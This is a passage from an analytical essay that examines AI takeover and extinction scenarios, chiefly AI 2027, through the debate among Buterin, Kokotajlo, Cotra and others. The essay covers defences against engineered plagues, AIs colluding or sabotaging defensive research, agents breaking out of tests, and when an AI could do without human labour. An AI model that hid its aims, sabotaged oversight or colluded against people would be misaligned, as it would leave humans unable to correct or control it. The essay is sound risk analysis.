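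However, attaching to a target is a modest achievement for a protein. The ten parts of the imaginary machine would still have to fit together, move and keep working inside a living thing or in the open air, and each failure at that stage could require another round of design. Researchers can't always tell from computer tests whether a design has improved in the ways that matter. OpenAI says in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that such tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not make the proteins more useful.

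Testing and manufacturing a product can take much longer than designing it, as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows. The company settled on the vaccine's sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it in December. Most of those eleven months went on trials and manufacturing. An attacker would skip many of the safety checks, but as Fodor points out, it would still want to be sure that its weapon would work the first time.

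### Moving material and hiding a plan

Even a finished design has to be built in large numbers and put in the right places. Kaveh, the physicist who objected to treating the world as a chessboard, thinks that takeover stories wrongly extend the idea of hacking from computers to physical things, by assuming that a superintelligence could copy the world's supply chains overnight or secretly prepare a simultaneous attack on the whole planet. He says that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an undetected, coordinated global operation would require "impossible logistics". He concludes that extinction within the decade, or in the foreseeable future, is highly unrealistic, but he doesn't think this makes AI safe or that companies should speed up.

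How much material an AI would need to move depends on what it is building. A million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 70,000 tonnes in total, which would fit on one large ore carrier. The world's carmakers produce more than a hundred times that weight in vehicles every month. Moving material is therefore not a major obstacle to the robot production in *AI 2027*, although making the motors and chips might be.

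Covering just 1% of the Earth's land with solar panels, at ten kilograms per square metre, would take about 15 billion tonnes of panels, which is more than all the cargo that ships carry in a year. An AI could make the panels close to where it wanted them, but it would have to build the mines and factories there first. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* mentions a design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system that could double in size within weeks if robot labour were abundant. Epoch AI can think of no other public example of this kind of engineering based on explicit assumptions about future AI. Until there are more, both Kaveh's "long time" and the dates in *AI 2027* are mostly guesses.

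Slow construction would also delay the extinction in *AI 2027* more than the takeover, because the AI has been in control for years by the time it runs out of room and attacks. The attack doesn't need materials on a planetary scale, because the disease mostly spreads by itself and the drones that hunt the survivors come from existing factories.

Kaveh's claim about detection is too strong as well. In September 2024, Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers at the same moment, after selling them to the organisation through front companies. Hezbollah was expecting Israeli attacks and had adopted pagers as a precaution. The operation shows that an attacker can prepare a synchronised strike through ordinary trade without the victims noticing, although this attacker was an experienced intelligence service and its target was one organisation, mostly in one country, which is far from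 an attack on everybody.

An AI could also avoid most of the experiments by using weapons that need no new science. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that even AIs of roughly human ability, if there were enough of them, might defeat humanity with the help of human allies, military robots and hacking. This answers much of Fodor's objection about invention, but not his objection about manufacturing. Armies also already guard existing weapons and train against them, so an AI that relied on them would have to win with greater numbers or by surprise.

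Working quickly means doing many things at once, which makes secrecy harder. To finish sixty experiments in a month, an AI needs sixty laboratories, with their staff, orders and deliveries. A single rented laboratory would attract much less attention but might need five years. This is a serious problem for a newly escaped AI that has to hide its existence, but a much smaller one for an AI that people have put in charge of research. Alexander expects a superintelligence, aligned or not, to ask for robot workers and automated biology laboratories early on because they speed up everything else. A government that inspected every laboratory and approved the budget might still not know what the AI had learned there, unless people or independent AIs could check the experiments.

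## Whether the capabilities assumed are consistent

A counter-capability is a defence or rival power that the technology in a scenario would also give to the AI's opponents. An independent AI that could check another AI's experiments is one example. Scenario writers usually describe the AI's new powers in much more detail than everyone else's. If they forget the counter-capabilities, the AI wins only because the scenario doesn't let its opponents use the same technology.

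A scenario may also be inconsistent about how powerful the AI is. If the AI has to kill people in order to win, it can't be all that powerful, yet it would have to be extremely powerful to kill people everywhere. A writer who assumes both has to explain how they could be true of the same AI.

### Cures for ageing but no defence against plague

In his July 2025 critique, Vitalik Buterin objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. Yet the scenario's own infographic includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, as well as mind uploading. He argues that a world capable of all this would not be limited to 2025's public health measures when the plague came in 2030. He left aside whether superhuman AI would arrive by 2027 and whether it would be dangerous by default.

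Buterin agrees that today's governments could not install many of his defences quickly. But he argues that *AI 2027* isn't about today's world, and that if technology leaps ahead in four years, it should do so for both sides. He had already been promoting such defences since late 2023 under the name d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). The idea is to speed up protective technologies more than those that help to harm people.

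Buterin begins with defences that engineers are already developing against disease. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can clean indoor air. Automatic tests could detect infections within hours, and sequencing machines could search the environment for unfamiliar viruses before anyone felt ill. Doctors might also strengthen people's immune systems in general, with products that are easier to make locally than Covid-19 vaccines were.

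He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings by a factor of 3, and even crude immune treatments by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each case to roughly 15 people if nobody is immune. Dividing 15 by 18 gives 0.83, so each case would infect fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak would die out.

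This calculation assumes that the measures protect everyone everywhere. If a share u of transmission happens where none of them apply, each case infects

15 × [u + (1 − u)/18]

people. With u at 20%, that is 3.7 people, and the disease spreads fast. To stop measles, the measures would have to cover almost 99% of transmission. For a disease that would otherwise infect three people per case, about 71% would be enough. An alarm needs far less coverage than this, because it only has to find the disease somewhere before it has spread everywhere. Since the plague in *AI 2027* depends on nobody noticing it, the sequencing machines may be Buterin's most valuable suggestion.

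He then adds defences from science fiction, since he considers the scenario science fiction already. People might wear a device that makes and injects whatever they need against a new infection, or have tiny filters in their noses and lungs. Local factories could produce all this without global supply chains. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover some weapons in *AI 2027*, such as mosquito-sized drones, but he doubts that these could produce a sudden, clean victory.

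Buterin thinks a good chance that a biological attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he doesn't predict that humans would win the war. A footnote in *AI 2027* supports him. Agent-5 puts off its coup because by waiting a few years it would lose only a "tiny sliver" of the space it could eventually colonise, while a failed coup might stop it for good. An AI that cautious would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail. But it could also use the time to weaken human defences, so it would stay deterred only as long as somebody outside its control maintained them.

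### Armies, computers and persuasion

An AI could combine disease with other methods. Buterin thinks his defences would still work if the AI does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate public discussion so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

He thinks the condition on physical security may or may not hold. Governments might all buy their systems from one large company, or they might choose a mixture of local and open-source technology. Kokotajlo agrees that the three conditions might prevent a single knockout blow. But he points out that France, for example, could have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to the huge robot army that Consensus-1 had built in America and China. Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, writes in the same discussion that America's police AIs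 probably couldn't match its military ones either. He suggests that the government might buy AI from several companies for different military units, so that no single system commands them all.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. At first, an attacker with a private superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. Ordinary programs would still have bugs, because companies would rather add features than perfect old code, but he expects people to take much more care over the systems that keep them alive. He argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code for those systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes.

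The falling bug rates he cites are weak evidence, because they come from a survey by an AI research tool and apply only to code written with the best security techniques. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors partly agree with him. In a footnote to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they cite an older theoretical paper as predicting that more capable AI will eventually favour cyberdefence. They disagree with him mostly about what happens before then.

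Both attackers and defenders got better tools in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, writes that AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If that is right, whoever has the most computing power wins. Just before Agent-4 appears in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and all of China together have about 30% of the world's AI computing power. The rest of the world could outspend them, at least until companies merged, though its AIs would be less capable.

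Formal verification could end this spending race for some programs, because an attacker can't overturn a correct proof by spending more. It means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that Buterin expects AI to make such proofs much more common. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he would divide systems into a highly secure core and less important parts that run in isolation. However, a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. It also assumes that the hardware works as described, so Buterin wants people to be able to verify chips as well.

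Buterin recommends defending against persuasion with a more fragmented internet and personal AIs that are loyal to their users. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on a person's phone for rumours and suspicious links. A person facing a superhuman persuader might then have help from a slightly less capable AI. Not everybody would need such an AI in time, because the most important decisions in *AI 2027* depend on a limited number of politicians, officials and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

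This would work well against lies and manipulation, but less well against Agent-5, which gains influence largely by giving better advice than anyone else. A loyal assistant might correctly confirm that each recommendation was excellent, but the danger would be how much power the recommendations were giving to one system. People would also have to ask the assistant about that power and be willing to act on the answer.

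### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo replied to the charge of inconsistency, "I don't see the contradiction." He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies buy, join or crush their competitors. Misaligned AIs then develop nearly all the new technology, including medicine, and leave out or sabotage whatever might stop them. Nobody can give politicians a trustworthy assistant, because the AIs of both OpenBrain and its Chinese rival are disloyal, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese assistant anyway.

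That removes the contradiction, but only by adding a merger that the race ending of *AI 2027* never describes. Early in the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. The American projects merge in the slowdown ending, and Kokotajlo says he would expect a merger in the race ending too. The plague's success therefore depends on a wave of corporate takeovers, and a reader who doubts that governments would allow them has good reason to doubt the rest.

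Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought sabotage might give the AIs away. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask an AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent defence that the AI had left out, this would be evidence that it was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it not to. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort.

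Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AIs to OpenAI. The public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and experts could list many reforms to prevent it. OpenAI hasn't adopted most of them, but people disagree about whether this is sinister or merely disappointing. The AIs could similarly fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered. Finnveden objected that OpenBrain has much more power over its AIs than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would make a difference if the whole company distrusted the AIs, but in his scenario the leadership trusts them and only a few junior employees are worried.

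Some defences would be harder to sabotage than others. Engineers don't need an AI to measure how many particles an air filter removes, and the idea of filtering air is already well known. But people might be unable to tell whether a treatment that reprograms the immune system had a hidden weakness. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore weaker against Buterin's simpler defences than against his futuristic ones, provided that someone installs them.

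Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while talking to chatbots. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. These are fair examples of people neglecting available protection. But companies do pay for computer security in advance, because they lose money when hackers succeed. Pandemic defences protect everyone, including those who don't pay, so they are more likely to need public money.

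Buterin wants defences to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. He argues that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance or policing system and use it against people, but could hardly do that with a lamp in a school. RAND researchers, writing about resilience to AI risk, also see a role for individuals, companies and local governments as well as national ones. Kokotajlo answers that society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armour. He thinks it matters most that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

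### How much a six-month lead is worth

Another company might build a trustworthy superintelligence six months after the leader. Kokotajlo accepts that this company could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he fears it would still lose, because the leading AI would find a plan it had missed or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by longer than that.

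Davidson thought a delay of six months would be fine, since both a takeover and the defences against it would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. If two sides start with equally large industries that double every d months once they begin expanding, but one side begins L months later, the leader's industry will be 2^(L/d) times as large.

| Time for industry to double | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead |
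|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Davidson is right about factories if they double once a year, as in *AI 2027*, because a six-month lead then makes the leader only about 40% bigger. Kokotajlo would be right if robots later doubled their numbers every few weeks, as they eventually might in the scenario. The table also assumes that both sides start with the same resources, whereas the misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* have the backing of the American and Chinese governments. But a defender that only wanted to install sensors and filters wouldn't need as large an industry as the attacker.

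A lead in research could matter much more. By September 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth about thirteen years of ordinary research, although progress would slow as it approached its limits. Buterin had recognised this danger himself in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that if all AIs improve exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead becomes a large one. The worst case would be a sudden breakthrough that let one AI make all the later discoveries first.

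The argument between Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore depends on whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength would exist and have the resources to act. If so, the plague in *AI 2027* would probably fail, or at least be very risky to attempt. Otherwise, people would be relying for most of Buterin's defences on the same AIs those defences were meant to stop. The main exceptions are simple defences that people install early and can test themselves.

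The evidence from 2026 was better for "nearly equal" than for "trustworthy". Schneier reports that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, partly because of its hacking abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a generally available OpenAI model was comparable. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke out of tests that year, so having several companies close in capability didn't mean that any of them had a trustworthy AI.

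### Whether several misaligned AIs would stay united

Buterin's hopes might still be met even if no AI were trustworthy, as long as the AIs opposed one another. Finnveden thinks they would more likely join forces to overthrow humanity and share the gains. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do this by jointly designing Consensus-1 to carry out their compromise. They then gradually replace themselves with it while each side monitors the other. If one of them broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would face opposition from the new AI on 30% of its own infrastructure, as well as from all of its rival's infrastructure.

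This works only because the AIs have learned how to give a superintelligence reliable aims, which the humans in the scenario never manage. Here *AI 2027* does explain why only one side has the ability. Agent-4 has many superhuman copies to work on the problem, while OpenBrain has about ten human specialists and an older AI whose judgement they can't trust. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, thinks the humans' best chance in 2028 might be to find out how AIs test each other's aims. The AIs would have to keep this method secret, which could be difficult if they were only somewhat superhuman.

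The commenter GideonF suggested under Kokotajlo's post that one AI might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs conspire and share everything equally, each gets a third. Humans might offer one of them 80% of everything in reach to help defeat the other two. Even if the conspiracy is certain to succeed with that AI's help, the AI should accept the humans' offer if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that they would win with its help and then keep their promise (since 0.42 × 80% is about a third).

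Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could never enforce such a deal, because the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them and would rig any tool it gave them to check its honesty. That is a strong reason not to rely on the deal, but the offer could still break up the conspiracy. Humans would then face one superintelligence instead of three, which is an improvement only if they gain time or information they can use.

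Davidson thought humans might be better than AIs at making deals, because humans have courts and contracts that they are used to respecting, whereas AIs that are lying and breaking the law to seize power have little reason to trust one another's promises. He added that an AI that cared much more about its first million dollars than its second would not need 80% of everything. Finnveden answered that the AIs would arrange to keep some bargaining power over each other instead of relying on promises. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. He also expected that once AIs passed some level of ability, humans couldn't judge which AI's accusations against the others were true.

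Neither GideonF nor Davidson had evidence about superintelligences, but they do show that the scenario in *AI 2027* works only if its AIs keep a secret that any one of them could benefit from revealing. This is easiest with two AIs, as in the scenario, and would get harder with twenty, unless companies had trained them so similarly that they had much the same goals.

### What Kokotajlo concedes

Besides admitting that a real conflict might be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo agreed that more time before superintelligence would leave more room for defences, that hostility to open-source AI carries its own risks, and that it is a mistake to treat one dominant, well-behaved AI as the only way forward. He still thought humanity's prospects were grim once companies and governments trusted a misaligned superintelligence, because it would be the better player and have "the better hand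 of cards".

A year later, Kokotajlo had moved closer to Buterin on policy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a July 2026 interview about his team's proposal for an agreement between America and China. The agreement would ban rapid, automated AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, and let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of AI capability. Kokotajlo still thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to escape human control, and that attackers may have the advantage in biology. He now wants roughly the balance of power that Buterin was counting on, but he expects that governments will have to create it deliberately.

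Petrini and Erkers have written the closest thing so far to the rival scenario that Kokotajlo requested. Their story, for which they interviewed Buterin and others, is about the spread of defensive technology. They aimed to make it plausible under specific conditions, so it describes a future in which defences succeed but doesn't show how people would defeat the misaligned AIs of *AI 2027*.

### A weak AI or a strong one

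Even if humans had no defences, an extinction scenario would need to explain why the AI kills them. An obvious reason is to win the conflict, but an AI powerful enough to kill everyone may not need to do so to win. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, discussed this in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win, but he calls this consideration a "rounding error" for a very powerful one. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources.

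Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would be harder for them to be sure of winning otherwise. His remarks and Christiano's lead to a dilemma for extinction scenarios, though neither of them presents it as an objection. An AI that must kill people to win is weak enough for submarines, remote islands and its own need for maintenance to be serious obstacles. But one strong enough to overcome all of these could win without killing anyone, so it would need some other reason to kill.

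A weak AI also has little reason to kill people who couldn't stop it, such as villagers on a remote island. Greenblatt's guesses reflect this. Leaving aside cases in which industrial expansion wipes people out, he thinks the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average but has only a 5% chance of causing extinction. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and the numbers are only one informed person's opinion.

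The Sable story avoids the dilemma by giving the extinction different causes from the struggle for power that precedes it. *AI 2027* does the same, but its explanation of the extinction is less convincing. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could completely overpower humanity, and most people wouldn't resist. Consensus-1 then kills them because they are in the way of its factories.

The AI that refused to hurry in 2027 kills eight billion people in 2030 to avoid building around them. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because acting quickly was dangerous in 2027, while by 2030 Consensus-1 thinks it can kill everyone at almost no risk, so even a tiny benefit is enough. But a motive that small would be easy to outweigh, especially if sparing people takes few resources. *AI 2027* says in another footnote that if the AI had a reason to preserve the Earth, it could get its materials from Mercury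 and the asteroids instead.

### An AI of intermediate strength

An AI might escape the dilemma if it could kill everyone before it could safely control them. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows for this, saying that an AI that had won without gaining complete dominance might be more likely to keep its power if it exterminated most people. Soares gives a more specific motive in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it.

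Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that running several superintelligent police officers to watch each human would take little energy compared with what humans get from food. Three per person would be about 25 billion AIs, which a large machine civilisation could easily run. But Agent-5 has only 400,000 copies when it first appears, so a new superintelligence might at first be unable to police everyone.

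An AI might not have to kill everyone to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. A rival would need a great many chips, and Kokotajlo's team thinks inspectors could verify a treaty between America and China because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. If human inspectors could do this, an AI that controlled the data centres and chip factories could presumably stop most attempts to build a rival. The remaining 1% might still be a threat, particularly if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed. Even so, the period in which the AI could kill everyone but not control them looks shorter than Soares suggests.

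An AI's abilities could also be uneven. If it mastered biology years before robotics, it could kill people before it could govern them. The self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario are an extreme example, since they reach everyone even though the AI has no police or army. Such an AI would have to be sure it no longer needed any of its victims. Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while, and this is most likely to matter when its strength is intermediate.

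The AI would also need a reason to kill people now rather than wait. If its power is growing, it will soon be able to control people without killing them, and a patient AI could hold off until then. A rival AI could give it a reason to hurry. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. Growing a few days faster could give one AI a much larger share of the resources, even though it gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has no rival, so this motive can't explain the killing.

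The balance of power that Buterin hopes for would therefore have mixed effects. Having several strong AIs would make it more likely that humans had an ally and that somebody exposed a conspiracy. But if the AIs were all misaligned and went to war with each other, they would have a reason to kill people that a single AI ruling the world would not have.

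## Whether an AI could do without human labour and trade

An AI might have reason to kill people, either to stop them building a rival or to make room for its factories, but it would have to consider what it would lose. At present it would lose nearly everything, because people run the power stations and chip plants that keep it working. Once it had built replacements for people, it might no longer need them, but it might still gain by trading with them. These reasons to keep people alive would run out at different times, and some protect people better than others. Trade might not protect them, for example, because the AI might also gain by robbing them.

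### The work that keeps AI running

AI systems are self-sufficient if they can keep their power supply, chips and factories running without human workers. Self-sufficiency is the last of RAND's four requirements for an AI to cause extinction. In a January 2026 post, Cotra sets a higher standard, under which the AIs must be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human has suddenly died.

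Electricity would be the most urgent problem. A data centre's backup generators usually hold enough diesel for a few days at most. After that, the data centre depends on the grid, which needs people to operate power stations, deliver fuel and mend lines after storms. AI Impacts adds that the grid contains countless parts that can break, and that people also make the replacements.

Chips would last longer, since AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Its steps are spread around the world, and each has only a few important companies. Somebody has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build a data centre and a power supply for the finished chips.

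Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is in engineers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies can make money by training AIs on this knowledge. A capable enough AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

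Trial and error takes time, though, and existing chips would be wearing out meanwhile. An AI that killed the engineers before learning to make chips would have to learn before its own hardware failed, a problem it would avoid by learning first.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole production system and work out how many humans could die without affecting the AIs. If the AIs needed 30 million workers, that would be less than 0.4% of the world's population. Those workers also need people to feed them, treat them and train their successors, so the number needed could be much higher. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep society working, but that doesn't require keeping everyone alive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable kills a tenth of humanity while it still needs human workers.

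### Korhonen's model

Dependence would matter most if an AI attacked too early. Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, presents a small interactive model of this danger. It asks whether an AI could build its own industry before the damage it did to human industry destroyed its computers. If it couldn't, killing all humans would be a "complicated murder-suicide". The model consists of three equations. Human industry recovers from damage but shrinks while the AI attacks it:

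dH/dt = rH·H·(1 − H) − D(M)·H

Machine industry grows only if the AI has both working computers and industrial support, so halving either one halves the rate of building. Meanwhile, the existing machines wear out:

dM/dt = rM·C·S(H,M)·(1 − M) − δM·M

Computing capacity drifts up or down towards whatever level the industrial support can maintain:

dC/dt = rC·(S(H,M) − C)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
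| H | Human industrial capacity |
| M | Industrial capacity that machines run without people |
| C | Working computing capacity available to the AI |
| t | Time, so dH/dt is how fast H is changing |
| rH | How quickly human industry recovers from damage |
| D(M) | How quickly the AI destroys human industry, which may depend on M if the AI is waiting for its own industry to mature |
| rM | How quickly the AI can build machine industry |
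| S(H,M) | Industrial support the AI can get from human industry, machine industry or both |
| δM | How quickly machine industry wears out |
| rC | How quickly computing capacity adjusts to the support available |

All capacities are measured on a unitless scale where 1 is full capacity. Machines provide little support until M approaches a "closure threshold", then their support rises steeply until they can replace human industry.

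Korhonen stresses that the parameters are illustrative and that the model gives no probabilities. The two cases below also use invented numbers, and they replace the steep rise with a switch, so that S equals H until M reaches 0.5 and equals 1 from then on. Both cases start with H and C at 1 and M at 0, with rH and rM at 0.1 and δM at 0.02.

In the first case, the AI attacks immediately with D at 0.6. Human industry falls to about 0.33 after two units of time and 0.07 after five. Machine industry, M, starts growing at 0.1 per unit of time, but it still relies on human support, which is vanishing. Even if computing capacity stayed at 1, the total support from human industry would be less than 2, so M could never exceed 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is short of 0.5. The case ends in joint collapse, as support falls towards zero, the computers fail and the half-built machine industry wears away.

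In the second case, the same AI leaves human industry alone until M reaches 0.7. H, C and S all stay at 1, so the equation for machine industry becomes

dM/dt = 0.1 × (1 − M) − 0.02 × M = 0.1 − 0.12 × M.

M passes 0.5 after about 7.6 units of time and reaches 0.7 after about 15. The AI then attacks as violently as before, and human industry collapses just as quickly. But S stays at 1 because machines now provide the support, so the computers keep running and M continues to rise towards 0.83.

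The AI is equally capable in both cases and succeeds in the second only because it waits. But if machine industry wore out faster, with δM at 0.15, M could never get above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.15) = 0.4, and the AI would still need people however long it waited. In this simplified version, waiting works only if rM/(rM + δM) is above the threshold, so the durability of machines matters as much as the speed of building them.

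The equations leave out some things that would help humans and others that would help the AI. In the model, the AI can damage human industry, but humans can't attack its factories or switch off its computers, so delay doesn't hurt the AI. It also has no rival AIs. However, it can't store spare chips and fuel before it attacks, or get by with far fewer computers than it has now. Cotra thinks AIs might be able to distil themselves into smaller models that need less hardware. An AI that could survive on 1% of the chips it had collected, with the rest as spares, might last much longer than the life of a single GPU if it had robots to replace the parts.

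### Why a patient AI might not be caught

One could reply to Korhonen that a clever AI would see the danger and choose the second case. AI Impacts answers that waiting would expose the AI. It would have to test its skills to be confident that it could rebuild its whole supply chain, and people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running a power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its aims.

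That is a good argument against an AI that builds its own industry in secret, but Cotra expects people to build most of it for profit. She thinks that as soon as AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers will race to automate, and that regulation and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most. Everyone would then know that an AI was running a chip plant without staff, but they would regard it as a commercial success. The AI would be able to test whether it could run the plant without people as part of its job. People would raise the alarm only if they treated automation itself as a danger sign, even when the AI had given them no other reason for suspicion.

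An AI might also make people do the work it couldn't. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than persuading a small, carefully chosen group, because people with the necessary skills live all over the world and have different loyalties. Lee describes how it could work in principle, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and an AI telling them exactly what to do. He thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks the system would need tens of millions of people because mines, forests and cables are so widely scattered.

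Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs might fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing everything else. It's hard to coerce ten million people secretly, but an AI that needed only a few thousand could rely on prisoners or willing helpers. The AI's dependence on human labour would then stop protecting everyone else before the AI was fully self-sufficient.

An AI could take over without being self-sufficient. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could rule the world securely while people still did essential physical tasks, and human rulers have always depended on the labour of their subjects. The objection therefore applies to extinction, and mostly affects when it could happen. Neither Sable nor Consensus-1 tries to kill everyone before machines can replace human workers, and the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario don't need human infrastructure. All three scenarios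 avoid Korhonen's collapse if their assumptions about machines are right.

### How soon machines could replace the workers

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether the main problem with robots is their brains or their bodies. Cotra suspects it is the brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and that the human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He thinks getting from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds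 of millions of cheap, durable robots would take another ten to twenty years. Six years before the interview, he had written that pavement delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

The world's factories already have 5 million ordinary industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, most often for transport and logistics. But most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements, and people still bring them parts and repair them.

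Humanoid robots could in principle take over those remaining jobs, and their numbers are growing much faster from a far lower base. Estimates of even current shipments differ by almost a factor of two. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint's finding that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, which implies about 22,000 in the first half of the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped over 40,000 in those six months.

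Few of these robots do the work an AI would need. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030.

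| Robots | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped, July–September 2026 (DIGITIMES) | about 5,300 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 (IFR) | about 50,000 |
| Humanoids shipped, forecast for 2030 (IDC) | about 42,500 |
| Robots built in *AI 2027*, end of 2028 | 1,000,000 |

Shipments of humanoid robots almost quadrupled in a year. If they kept quadrupling every year, they would reach a million a month around the middle of 2030, about a year and a half later than in *AI 2027*. IDC expects much slower growth. *AI 2027* gets its figure by assuming that a superintelligence redesigns the robots and that two governments are eager to build its factories. Neither the extrapolation nor IDC's forecast includes those assumptions.

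Suppose an AI had to replace the labour of 20 million people. A robot that worked day and night could put in as many hours as four people with ordinary jobs, so 5 million robots might be enough if they were as skilful as people. Manufacturers would need almost ten years to make that many at IDC's rate for 2030, but five months at the rate in *AI 2027*. If each robot lasted only five years, the number in use at IDC's rate would level off at about 2.6 million.

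Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. The growth in 2026 is some evidence of this kind. But he also wants to see them become cheap and easy to repair, and shipment figures can't show that, because they count a robot that performs at a theme park for an afternoon the same as one that maintains a power station for five years. Cotra adds that a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, in which case robot sales would give no warning.

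### Comparative advantage

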